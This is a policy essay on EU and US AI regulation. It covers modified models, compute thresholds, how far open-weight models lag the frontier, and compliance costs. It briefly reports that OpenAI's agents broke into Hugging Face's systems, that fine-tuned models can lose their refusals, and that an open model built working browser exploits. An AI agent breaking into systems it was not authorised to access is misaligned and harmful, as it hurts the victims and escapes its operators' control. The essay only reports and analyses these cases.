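A regulator could instead compare the two models directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, presents two ways to do this.

The first compares the models' abilities in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences. Suppose the original scores 4, 4, 3 and 5, and the modified model scores 4, 5, 3 and 4.5. The differences are 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, which total 1.5, so the modified model would count as new if the limit were 1. The regulator could instead use only the largest difference, but Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes changes in every domain and better tracks a series of modifications. If two companies each raised one score by 0.8, a comparison with the original would show a total change of 1.6.

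The second method compares the models' answers to individual questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the method subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 90% and expected agreement is 70%, the similarity is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between two independent models of the same accuracy. The regulator would treat the modified model as new if its score fell below a chosen threshold. This method can detect a change in a narrow subject such as chemistry only if the regulator includes questions on that subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because general-purpose models are defined by their broad abilities.

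That preference creates a problem for safety. A model that has lost its refusals has almost the same abilities as before, so its ability scores hardly change, but it will now help a criminal. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest measuring them in future work. Their methods also don't treat added tools or scaffolding as changes to the model. The behavioural approach would therefore miss some of the same dangers as the one-third rule unless the regulator added tests of refusals.

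Compute could still serve as an easier substitute for these tests, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that experiments must first show how well it predicts changes in behaviour. They point out that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. The Commission chose its one-third figure because it expected modifications of that size to change a model significantly. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a limit, because they consider that a legal and political choice.

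The one-third rule for modifiers appears to be unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules published on 18 July 2026, but this may be a mistake for 2025, since the existing guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. The article describes no change to the rule. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can definitively interpret the Act.

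### What downstream companies owe and what they need to know

Companies that don't become providers of a model can still have duties for their products. Meyers and colleagues summarise the rules for high-risk systems, which will cover recruitment from December 2027. In the recruitment example, the software firm will have to monitor its screening tool after release, keep logs and report serious incidents to the authorities. The supermarket will have to follow the firm's instructions, monitor the tool, share relevant performance data and report serious incidents to the firm and the authorities.

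A company can also acquire these duties by changing what a product is for. If the change turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the company may become the provider of the new system, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A bank that adapts a general office assistant to score loan applications could become a provider this way, and the assistant's original provider may then have to help the bank comply.

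Responsibility can shift to another firm when a developer keeps its model out of the EU. Suppose an American developer clearly prohibits any use of its model in the Union, but a Canadian firm obtains the model in Canada, builds it into an app and sells the app in France. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Canadian firm should count as the model's provider. It would have to document training that it didn't carry out and, if the model has systemic risk, meet the duties under Article 55 as well. The easiest way for the firm to avoid these duties is not to sell the app in the Union.

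In more ordinary cases, downstream companies depend on what the developer tells them. The software firm needs to know which languages and kinds of applicant the developer tested and what errors it found. It also needs to know when the developer plans to change the model, because an update could suddenly alter the rankings. A company that trains the model further also needs to know how much compute the original training used, so that it can apply the one-third rule. Responsibility after a modification may rest with the original provider, the modifier or both, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends settling such matters by contract. A small firm may have little bargaining power with a large developer.

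For high-risk systems, the Act requires a written agreement on how suppliers will share information and provide help. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Information sharing is weaker outside the high-risk rules. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, found that the Act does not require providers of models without systemic risk and downstream companies to tell each other about serious incidents. If such a model caused the same failure in ten companies' products, each company might treat it as a fault in its own product, and the developer might never learn that the model needed correcting.

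## Whether the largest models carry the greatest risk

A law that holds original developers responsible still has to choose which ones to cover, and the AI Act and the American state laws do so mainly by training compute. A compute threshold can be useful as long as it picks out the models that deserve a closer look, even if, as critics object, compute doesn't measure danger.

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this narrower claim in *Training Compute Thresholds*, where they call the threshold an "initial filter". If a model crosses it, the developer has to test the model and assess its risks, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. American environmental regulators similarly carry out a thorough pollution assessment only if contaminants exceed a set concentration.

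Heim and Koessler add that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional its consequences should be. They think the AI Act largely follows this principle, since much of Article 55 is about finding out what a model can do. But the Act also requires providers to protect their models against theft, and the provider of a harmless model must meet all the duties until the Commission accepts its arguments for an exemption. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards if developers can drop them once they prove unnecessary. Their defence of the Act therefore depends on how quickly the Commission grants exemptions.

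### Three links between compute and danger

The filter works only if models with more training compute tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler divide this relationship into three links. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to be more dangerous, because they can help with worse crimes and people rely on them more.

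Each link in the chain from compute to danger is imperfect, so the overall relationship is weaker than any single link. If, for illustration, each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and each step depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then be a poor way to rank two leading models by danger, but it could still separate the leading models from the thousands of small ones.

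Training compute predicts a model's loss more reliably than its capabilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3. The smaller versions scored close to zero, and the ability appeared abruptly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, mention such jumps as one obstacle to predicting a large model's performance from smaller ones. Another is inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse at a task. A regulator therefore can't calculate in advance whether a dangerous ability will appear at 5 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

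How much danger a model's capabilities create depends partly on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

### Evidence that capability rises with compute

The fairest tests compare models that one developer trained at about the same time, because the training methods are then similar. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used these models' benchmark scores to estimate how much a model improves with pretraining compute. The post then predicted the performance of GPT-4.5, assuming that OpenAI had pretrained it with ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

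In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within two days of each other. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, while gpt-oss-120b scored 141. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later.

Comparisons between models from different years and developers are less favourable to compute. The table uses Epoch's estimates from May 2026.

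| Model | Released | Training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 146 |
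| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 148 |

Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. Yet of those two, only GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Epoch's estimates generally leave out later training that the Commission would count. GPT-5's score probably lies between 146 and 158 and Kimi K2.5's between 145 and 155, so either could be the more capable model. Even so, this uncertainty is too small to explain the difference between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4. More compute produces more capability when training methods are the same, but methods improve so quickly that a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse filter every year.

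### Hooker's critique and what has happened since

In July 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker called the existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She noted that Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of its parameters, and that more and more large models on a public leaderboard were losing to the best small one. She attributed this to better data and training methods.

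Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised, but she noted that these problems already appear in models far below either threshold. She recommended a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, along with an index combining several measures of risk.

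Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. She compares models by parameter count, which doesn't determine training compute alone. Many of her comparisons are also between newer and older models, so they show that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, not that compute doesn't matter. Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the purpose of a threshold, since exceptions are more acceptable when it is used as a filter than when it is used to measure danger.

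Later events have supported parts of both positions. Hooker warned that thresholds ignored the compute a model uses when it answers, and within months reasoning models had made that compute much more important. But she also criticised the 10^26 FLOP threshold because no model in use had reached it, and Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed it the following year. She had complained, too, that the rules did not specify what counts as training compute, and the Commission has since specified much of it. Hooker maintains her main point, and argues in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relationship between compute and performance remains highly uncertain.

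### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers train this ability mainly after pretraining, and users can then improve the answers by letting the model work longer. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this undermines laws based on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pretraining runs. He also reports that pretraining may be running short of text, since one estimate puts the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens and leading models already use about 15 trillion.

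According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. With the new techniques, they can achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training can reduce the pretraining budget to $20 million and keep the other unchanged.

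Epoch judged that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at tasks such as coding and search. If OpenAI had kept scaling up as it did with earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

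Public estimates vary on how much the training compute of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differed. In mid-2025, Epoch listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as its later estimate for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as tmychow assumes, it took about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or three times as much as GPT-5.

On either figure, GPT-5 is evidence that the largest model is not always the best, but its training compute is still more than six times the European threshold, so that threshold covers it. The American state laws set a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is right, the model fell below that threshold, so OpenAI's best model at the time was not a frontier model under those laws.

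Caputo feared that the AI Act could cover reasoning models only by stretching the words "cumulative compute used for training". The Commission's later guidelines do count reinforcement learning that changes a model's parameters, which matters more as such training grows. Epoch cites an estimate that it can grow tenfold every four months, which would turn the $2 million in its illustration into $200 million after eight months. Epoch therefore expected the slowdown in training compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed to check. Reasoning models have made out of date Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining, which they gave because later training usually added about 1% to the compute.

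Compute used to run a model is a more lasting problem, because the Act still doesn't count it. But it makes both large and small models more capable, so it affects their ranking less than their absolute abilities. Heim and Koessler doubted that enhancements after pretraining would let a model skip several generations, but suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future enhancements. The tenfold saving in pretraining that Epoch describes would use up that whole margin.

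### Smaller models that learn from larger ones

Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability, because a student model needs far less compute than its teacher did. DeepSeek's success made this a practical concern for the Commission in early 2025, although distillation only partly explained the company's efficiency. In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

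In distillation, a student model normally needs a teacher that already has the ability it is learning. Distillation is therefore strong evidence that dangerous abilities will spread beyond the largest models, but weak evidence against the claim that they appear in those models first. That order is not guaranteed, because a developer can use further training to push a student past its teacher in a particular subject.

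### How quickly a capability falls below the threshold

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability even without a teacher. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = log 10 ÷ log r

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP will require 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same reduction takes about 1.3 years.

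| Annual reduction factor | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The factors of 1.8 and 5.3 are the low and high ends of the range of estimates that Epoch cites, and six is slightly above that range. The factor of 2.5 corresponds to older research, cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months.

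Comparing individual models doesn't narrow the range much. DeepSeek-V3.2, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of about 15 a year. But Epoch's estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the annual factor could be anywhere from about 3.5 to about 60. Some of the gain may also come from distillation.

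Falling hardware prices speed up the spread of a capability without changing the compute it requires. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, this means a capability that costs $112 million to train today will cost $11 million in about 1.6 years.

To keep covering the same level of capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler treat that pace as an upper limit, because the same capability becomes less dangerous if society learns to defend against it. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less of a threat once companies have used similar models to fix them.

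### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

The delay before anyone can download a comparable model is much shorter than 1.3 years. Most estimates put it at between three and seven months:

| Source | Date | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
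| Epoch | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure is an average for the period since January 2026, when the best open-weight models were also eight points behind on Epoch's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than in October. On cyber tasks, the gap had narrowed from the AI Security Institute's earlier figure of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

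The true delay may be nearly eight months instead of four. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Another difficulty, according to Interconnects, is that standard tests run models in simple software instead of the coding tools in which developers train them.

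Algorithmic progress alone can't explain such a short delay. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. Even if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of six each year, they would have cut it by a factor of only 2.3 in that period. Distillation could explain some of the difference, as could an error in the estimate for GPT-5.

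Under the AI Act, the compute used to train these models matters as much as their scores. Epoch's data include eight open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot, released between May 2025 and January 2026. Each took between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly half the Act's threshold. Unless uncounted training puts a model above the threshold, its developer has systemic-risk duties for it only if the Commission designates the model.

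Suppose a leading developer finds in January that its new model can break into well-defended company networks. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. By May or August, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities and no effective restrictions. The law will have controlled the ability for a few months and given the authorities an early warning, but it won't have stopped criminals from getting it. Designation would help only if it were fast, and under the Digital Services Act the Commission took ten months to designate ChatGPT after OpenAI published its user numbers.

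### Whether the warning gives others time to prepare

Supporters of thresholds reply that a warning is valuable in itself. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators should concentrate on those.

The claim that the largest models carry the greatest risk no longer fits the evidence if taken literally. Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while some much larger models, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their rivals. The claim is more convincing when applied to the largest developers. GPT-5 was probably not OpenAI's largest model, but it came from one of the few companies that could afford so many experiments. This is an argument for selecting companies by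 their spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

Cyber capability is the best recent example of the pattern. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. It calls the delay before open-weight models catch up "preparation time" in which defenders with access to the closed models can act. A software company could use those months to find and fix flaws in its own software.

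Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the defender. A browser maker can release a fix within days, but a hospital may have equipment it can't update for years. Even browser users are exposed for a while. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

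### When the largest developers give no warning

Specialised biological models may become dangerous before any leading developer has built something similar. Heim and Koessler distinguish language models trained on biological data from narrower tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. The narrower tools generally take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on data quality. Training a tool with 10^23 FLOP would cost about $110,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which many university laboratories could afford.

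A lower compute threshold for biology would cover many researchers, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether it would make sense. Executive Order 14110 included such a threshold. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules don't cover a tool that only predicts protein structures, because it isn't a general-purpose model. Controls on dangerous data or on the companies that make DNA to order would be more direct.

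Theft of a model's weights removes the delay that gives defenders time to prepare. If a thief copies a model before its release, the public could be exposed to its risks before defenders have had any access to it. This weakens the argument about preparation time, but it supports duties on the largest developers, because they hold the weights most worth stealing.

A follower with weak safeguards can pose a greater risk than a more capable leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack from each of two models. The leader's safeguards stop all but one attempt, which has a 10% chance of leading to a successful attack. The follower's model stops none, and each attempt has a 5% chance. On average, the leader's model leads to 0.1 successful attacks and the follower's to 50. Real models also differ in their safeguards. The Decoder reports that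 the safeguards of open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to them. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't include open ones.

In this example, the leader's model still provided the first evidence that such attacks were possible. A government that acts on this evidence can prepare for the follower's model, but duties on the leader don't improve the follower's safeguards.

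### Missing dangerous models and covering harmless ones

A threshold can miss a model that deserves a closer look or cover one that doesn't. In 2025 Regnier described both errors to Out-Law, saying that large numbers of models were probably above the European threshold and that DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. Raising the threshold would cover fewer models that don't need a closer look but miss more that do.

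| Threshold | Models it tends to miss | Models it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Efficient recent models just below it | Old or inefficient models |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue (American states) | Strong models trained with less compute, and those of laboratories with little revenue | Few so far |
| A tenth of the largest training run | Dangerous models well behind the leaders | Few |
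| Ten million users | Powerful models with few users | Popular models of modest ability |
| $1 billion in AI research spending | Distilled models from small companies | Minor models from large companies |

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers some models needlessly and misses others that should be covered, while the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP mainly misses models. This could change as computing becomes cheaper, because mediocre models will eventually pass 10^26 FLOP too. And if better algorithms make an ordinary 10^25 FLOP model as capable as today's leading models, there may be good reason to cover it, unless society has adapted to those capabilities by then.

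Regulating a harmless model is also an easier mistake to correct than missing a dangerous one. The Commission can lift the duties once it finds they aren't needed, though some work will have been wasted. A dangerous model can't be recalled from everyone who has downloaded it, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". This difference favours a low threshold with a light first step, such as notification and a basic test.

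Lowering the European threshold to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover all eight open-weight models in Epoch's data. It would also cover models that were surpassed long ago, such as Qwen2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Designating only the strongest of the eight would be more precise, but the Commission may learn what such a model can do only after the weights are public if the developer has not notified it.

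## Effects on compliance costs, competition and supervision

When a law covers a harmless model, the developer pays for work that makes nobody safer. This matters more to a small company than to a large one because much of the work is the same at any size. Whether it has 60 employees or 6,000, a company has to interpret the law, write a safety framework, organise the tests and answer the regulator's questions.

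### The same cost for a small and a large developer

If the systemic-risk duties cost every developer $5 million a year (ten specialists at $300,000 each, plus $2 million for outside testing), a developer with a $50 million annual budget would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with a $5 billion budget would spend 0.1%. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million would pay for almost half of a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so the smaller developer might have to give up research to pay for compliance.

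Some compliance costs grow with a company's size, because a developer with more models has more to test and a larger computing cluster is more expensive to protect. If compliance cost $2 million plus 1% of spending, the smaller developer would pay $2.5 million, or 5% of its budget, and the larger one $52 million, or just over 1%. As a share of budget, the smaller developer's burden would be about five times the larger one's, instead of a hundred times if both paid the same fixed amount.

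Complying with a law costs a company less if it already does what the law requires. Rinehart (2025) reports in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, argued that the bill would not require many changes from the vast majority of AI companies. That is plausible for established laboratories with safety teams, but a newcomer would have to hire such a team.

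A developer that spends $50 million a year could afford to cross the European threshold. It is very unlikely to face the full duties under the American state laws, because those apply only to developers with a large revenue and a far more expensive training run.

### Published estimates of the cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what it would have cost a developer, per model, to comply with the European Parliament's proposal for the Act, which the think tank considered the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need five extra staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year, and that testing would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. The estimate also includes a second external evaluation in case the model fails the first, and €360,000 for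 documentation and quality management.

The table adds up these components.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Between the smallest and the largest model, the investment grows 33-fold but the compliance cost rises by only about 70%, so most of the estimated cost is fixed.

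The percentages look small partly because The Future Society assumes that developers buy their chips and spend €41 million on staff, even for the smallest of the three models. In 2024 the European Commission put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at tens of millions of euros. If training costs €30 million, a compliance cost of €0.98 million is more than 3% of that. The Future Society also left out the cost of protecting a model against theft, which Article 55 now requires. It used its results to argue for stricter rules on models from 10^24 FLOP, so it had a reason to want a low figure, although several of its assumptions were cautious.

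Rinehart asked several language models to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an illustrative $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. For a company with $500 million in revenue, even the higher figure is about 0.1% of that revenue.

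These are guesses by language models about a bill that has since changed. The final law does not require the regular independent audits in the version they read, but it does require registration and regular summaries of risks from internal use. Rinehart's earlier work on the method, AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, warns that estimates of compliance costs are notoriously unreliable. Even so, Rinehart, who opposed the bill, and The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, both estimated direct costs that a leading developer could easily afford.

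Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that auditing a frontier developer would cost about $300,000 to $600,000 at a low level of assurance, $1 million or more at a higher level, and several million dollars a year for the most thorough audits. They describe the uncertainty as very high. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but those audits needn't match any of these levels.

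Discussions of the AI Act often cite two larger figures, a cost of up to €400,000 and an increase of up to 17% in development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both, but neither is an estimate of what it costs to comply with the duties on models with systemic risk.

These estimates exclude the cost of delaying a release. If a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion in its first year, each week of delay postpones about $19 million in sales. A two-week safety review could cost more than all the staff and auditors, although the developer might recover some of the sales later.

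Overlapping state laws also raise compliance costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* points out that large developers will face overlapping duties in California, New York and Illinois from January 2027, with different deadlines for reporting incidents. The states' shared definitions make it easier to determine who is covered, but a company near a threshold may have to pay for legal advice even if it turns out to have no duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* recommends recording the company's compute assumptions, its affiliates' revenue and its connections to the state in a memorandum.

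### Newcomers, growing companies and established rivals

Thresholds spare many newcomers the heaviest duties. If Article 55 applied to every general-purpose model, a start-up that had spent $1 million on a training run would need a safety framework and adversarial testing. Under the Act, it needs neither unless its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates the model. The European threshold depends on the size of the model rather than the developer, so a start-up with a large model is covered. The Code of Practice, in the copy from the Future of Life Institute, partly makes up for this because it allows small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, exemptions from some reporting commitments.

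Interviews about the AI Act suggest that rules with no size threshold can put small companies at a disadvantage. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations in September and October 2025. Participants reported that small companies found compliance disproportionately hard. Some said customers were turning to large providers because they assumed those providers' products were more likely to comply. The head of Zana Technologies, a health technology company, said that a start-up making a high-risk device has to hire a regulatory officer on the first day, along with a chief technology officer.

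The sample was small, and many of the complaints concerned high-risk products rather than the largest models. The complaints are evidence that broad duties can help large companies win customers from small ones, which is a reason to have thresholds, but they don't show that Article 55 has this effect.

A threshold can also discourage a company from growing, because all the extra duties begin at once. A compute threshold is easy to avoid. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could shorten it by a tenth to stay below the European threshold, and its model would hardly be worse. A revenue threshold is much more expensive to avoid. A frontier developer with $490 million in revenue that expected to grow by half would have to turn away about $235 million in sales to stay below a $500 million threshold and avoid duties that might cost a few million.

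There is no clear sign yet that developers are keeping training compute just below 10^25 FLOP. The eight open-weight models in Epoch AI's data used only about half that amount, and a developer trying only to stay below the threshold could have used much more. Some developers may have left room below the threshold for later training, but limited access to chips and better training methods explain the figures just as well.

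Another concern is that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies could meet most of the draft's heaviest requirements. Several large developers then signed the final Code, but signing a code for complying with an existing law doesn't show that a company wanted the law. Meta, which could easily afford to comply, refused to sign.

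The thresholds also limit what a large company could gain from such a strategy, because the duties can't raise the costs of a rival well below the threshold. The most exposed companies are those, such as Mistral AI, that have just crossed it and are still much smaller than the leaders.

### The lobbying of 2022 and 2023

While the AI Act was being drafted, several large companies argued for fewer duties on model developers. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents collected by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying. In 2022, Google told EU commissioners' offices that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" because they have no specific purpose. Microsoft signed an industry letter arguing that the Act didn't need a section on general-purpose AI. The Software Alliance, a lobby group that Microsoft founded,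 wanted the duties to fall on whoever used such a system for a high-risk purpose.

OpenAI argued in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk, and succeeded, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it continued to support the EU's safety goals.

The companies had a fair point about conditions of use they couldn't foresee, such as a hospital's local abbreviations, but their argument was weaker for dangers that arise in training. In April 2023, more than 50 institutions and AI experts signed an open letter against exempting general-purpose AI. One signatory, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, said an exemption would spare the companies that make the most important choices about how models work.

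In November 2023 the strongest resistance to binding rules for foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models, came from European governments, including France, Germany and Italy. Parliament's representatives reportedly left a meeting on 9 November two hours early because opposition from member states was so strong, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The law firm attributes the governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both feared that strict rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors.

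The three governments wanted model developers to regulate themselves, with strict rules only for high-risk applications. Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that these rules would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Meyer suspected that the governments wanted to help domestic companies. The German companies SAP and Bosch had invested in Aleph Alpha, and Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Macron's digital minister until the year before, led Mistral's lobbying. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity.

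The dispute nearly stopped the whole Act, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The final law kept binding duties for model developers but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk. Mistral and Aleph Alpha have since signed the Code of Practice.

TIME reported in late 2023 that large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the Act throughout its development. They and their European challengers were therefore both trying to reduce the duties on developers, which doesn't fit a simple account in which large companies use regulation against small ones. A company's position in the supply chain explained its lobbying better than its size did.

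Small companies that only build on models have the opposite interest, because they need information from the developer and don't want to take on its share of the work. The Future Society lists start-ups and other small companies among those who objected in 2023 to exempting general-purpose models. In the 2025 interviews, participants complained that companies often fine-tuned models without the technical information they needed, and that the original developers distanced themselves from liability for modified versions.

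The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told the same researchers that limits on the use of sensitive data made it hard for small firms to test their products for bias. A year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the alliance complained of too little action on large developers and criticised Europe's "silence", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

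In the United States, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress has objected to the thresholds. It warned that tests based on computing costs could cover harmless systems and overlook risky small models, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

### What banks did near a size threshold

American banking law has used size thresholds for much longer than AI law has, so economists can study how companies respond. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. According to a presentation of *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021), the act required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession, and to set up risk committees with independent directors. Banks with more than $50 billion faced additional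 capital and liquidity requirements and had to write annual plans for winding themselves up if they failed.

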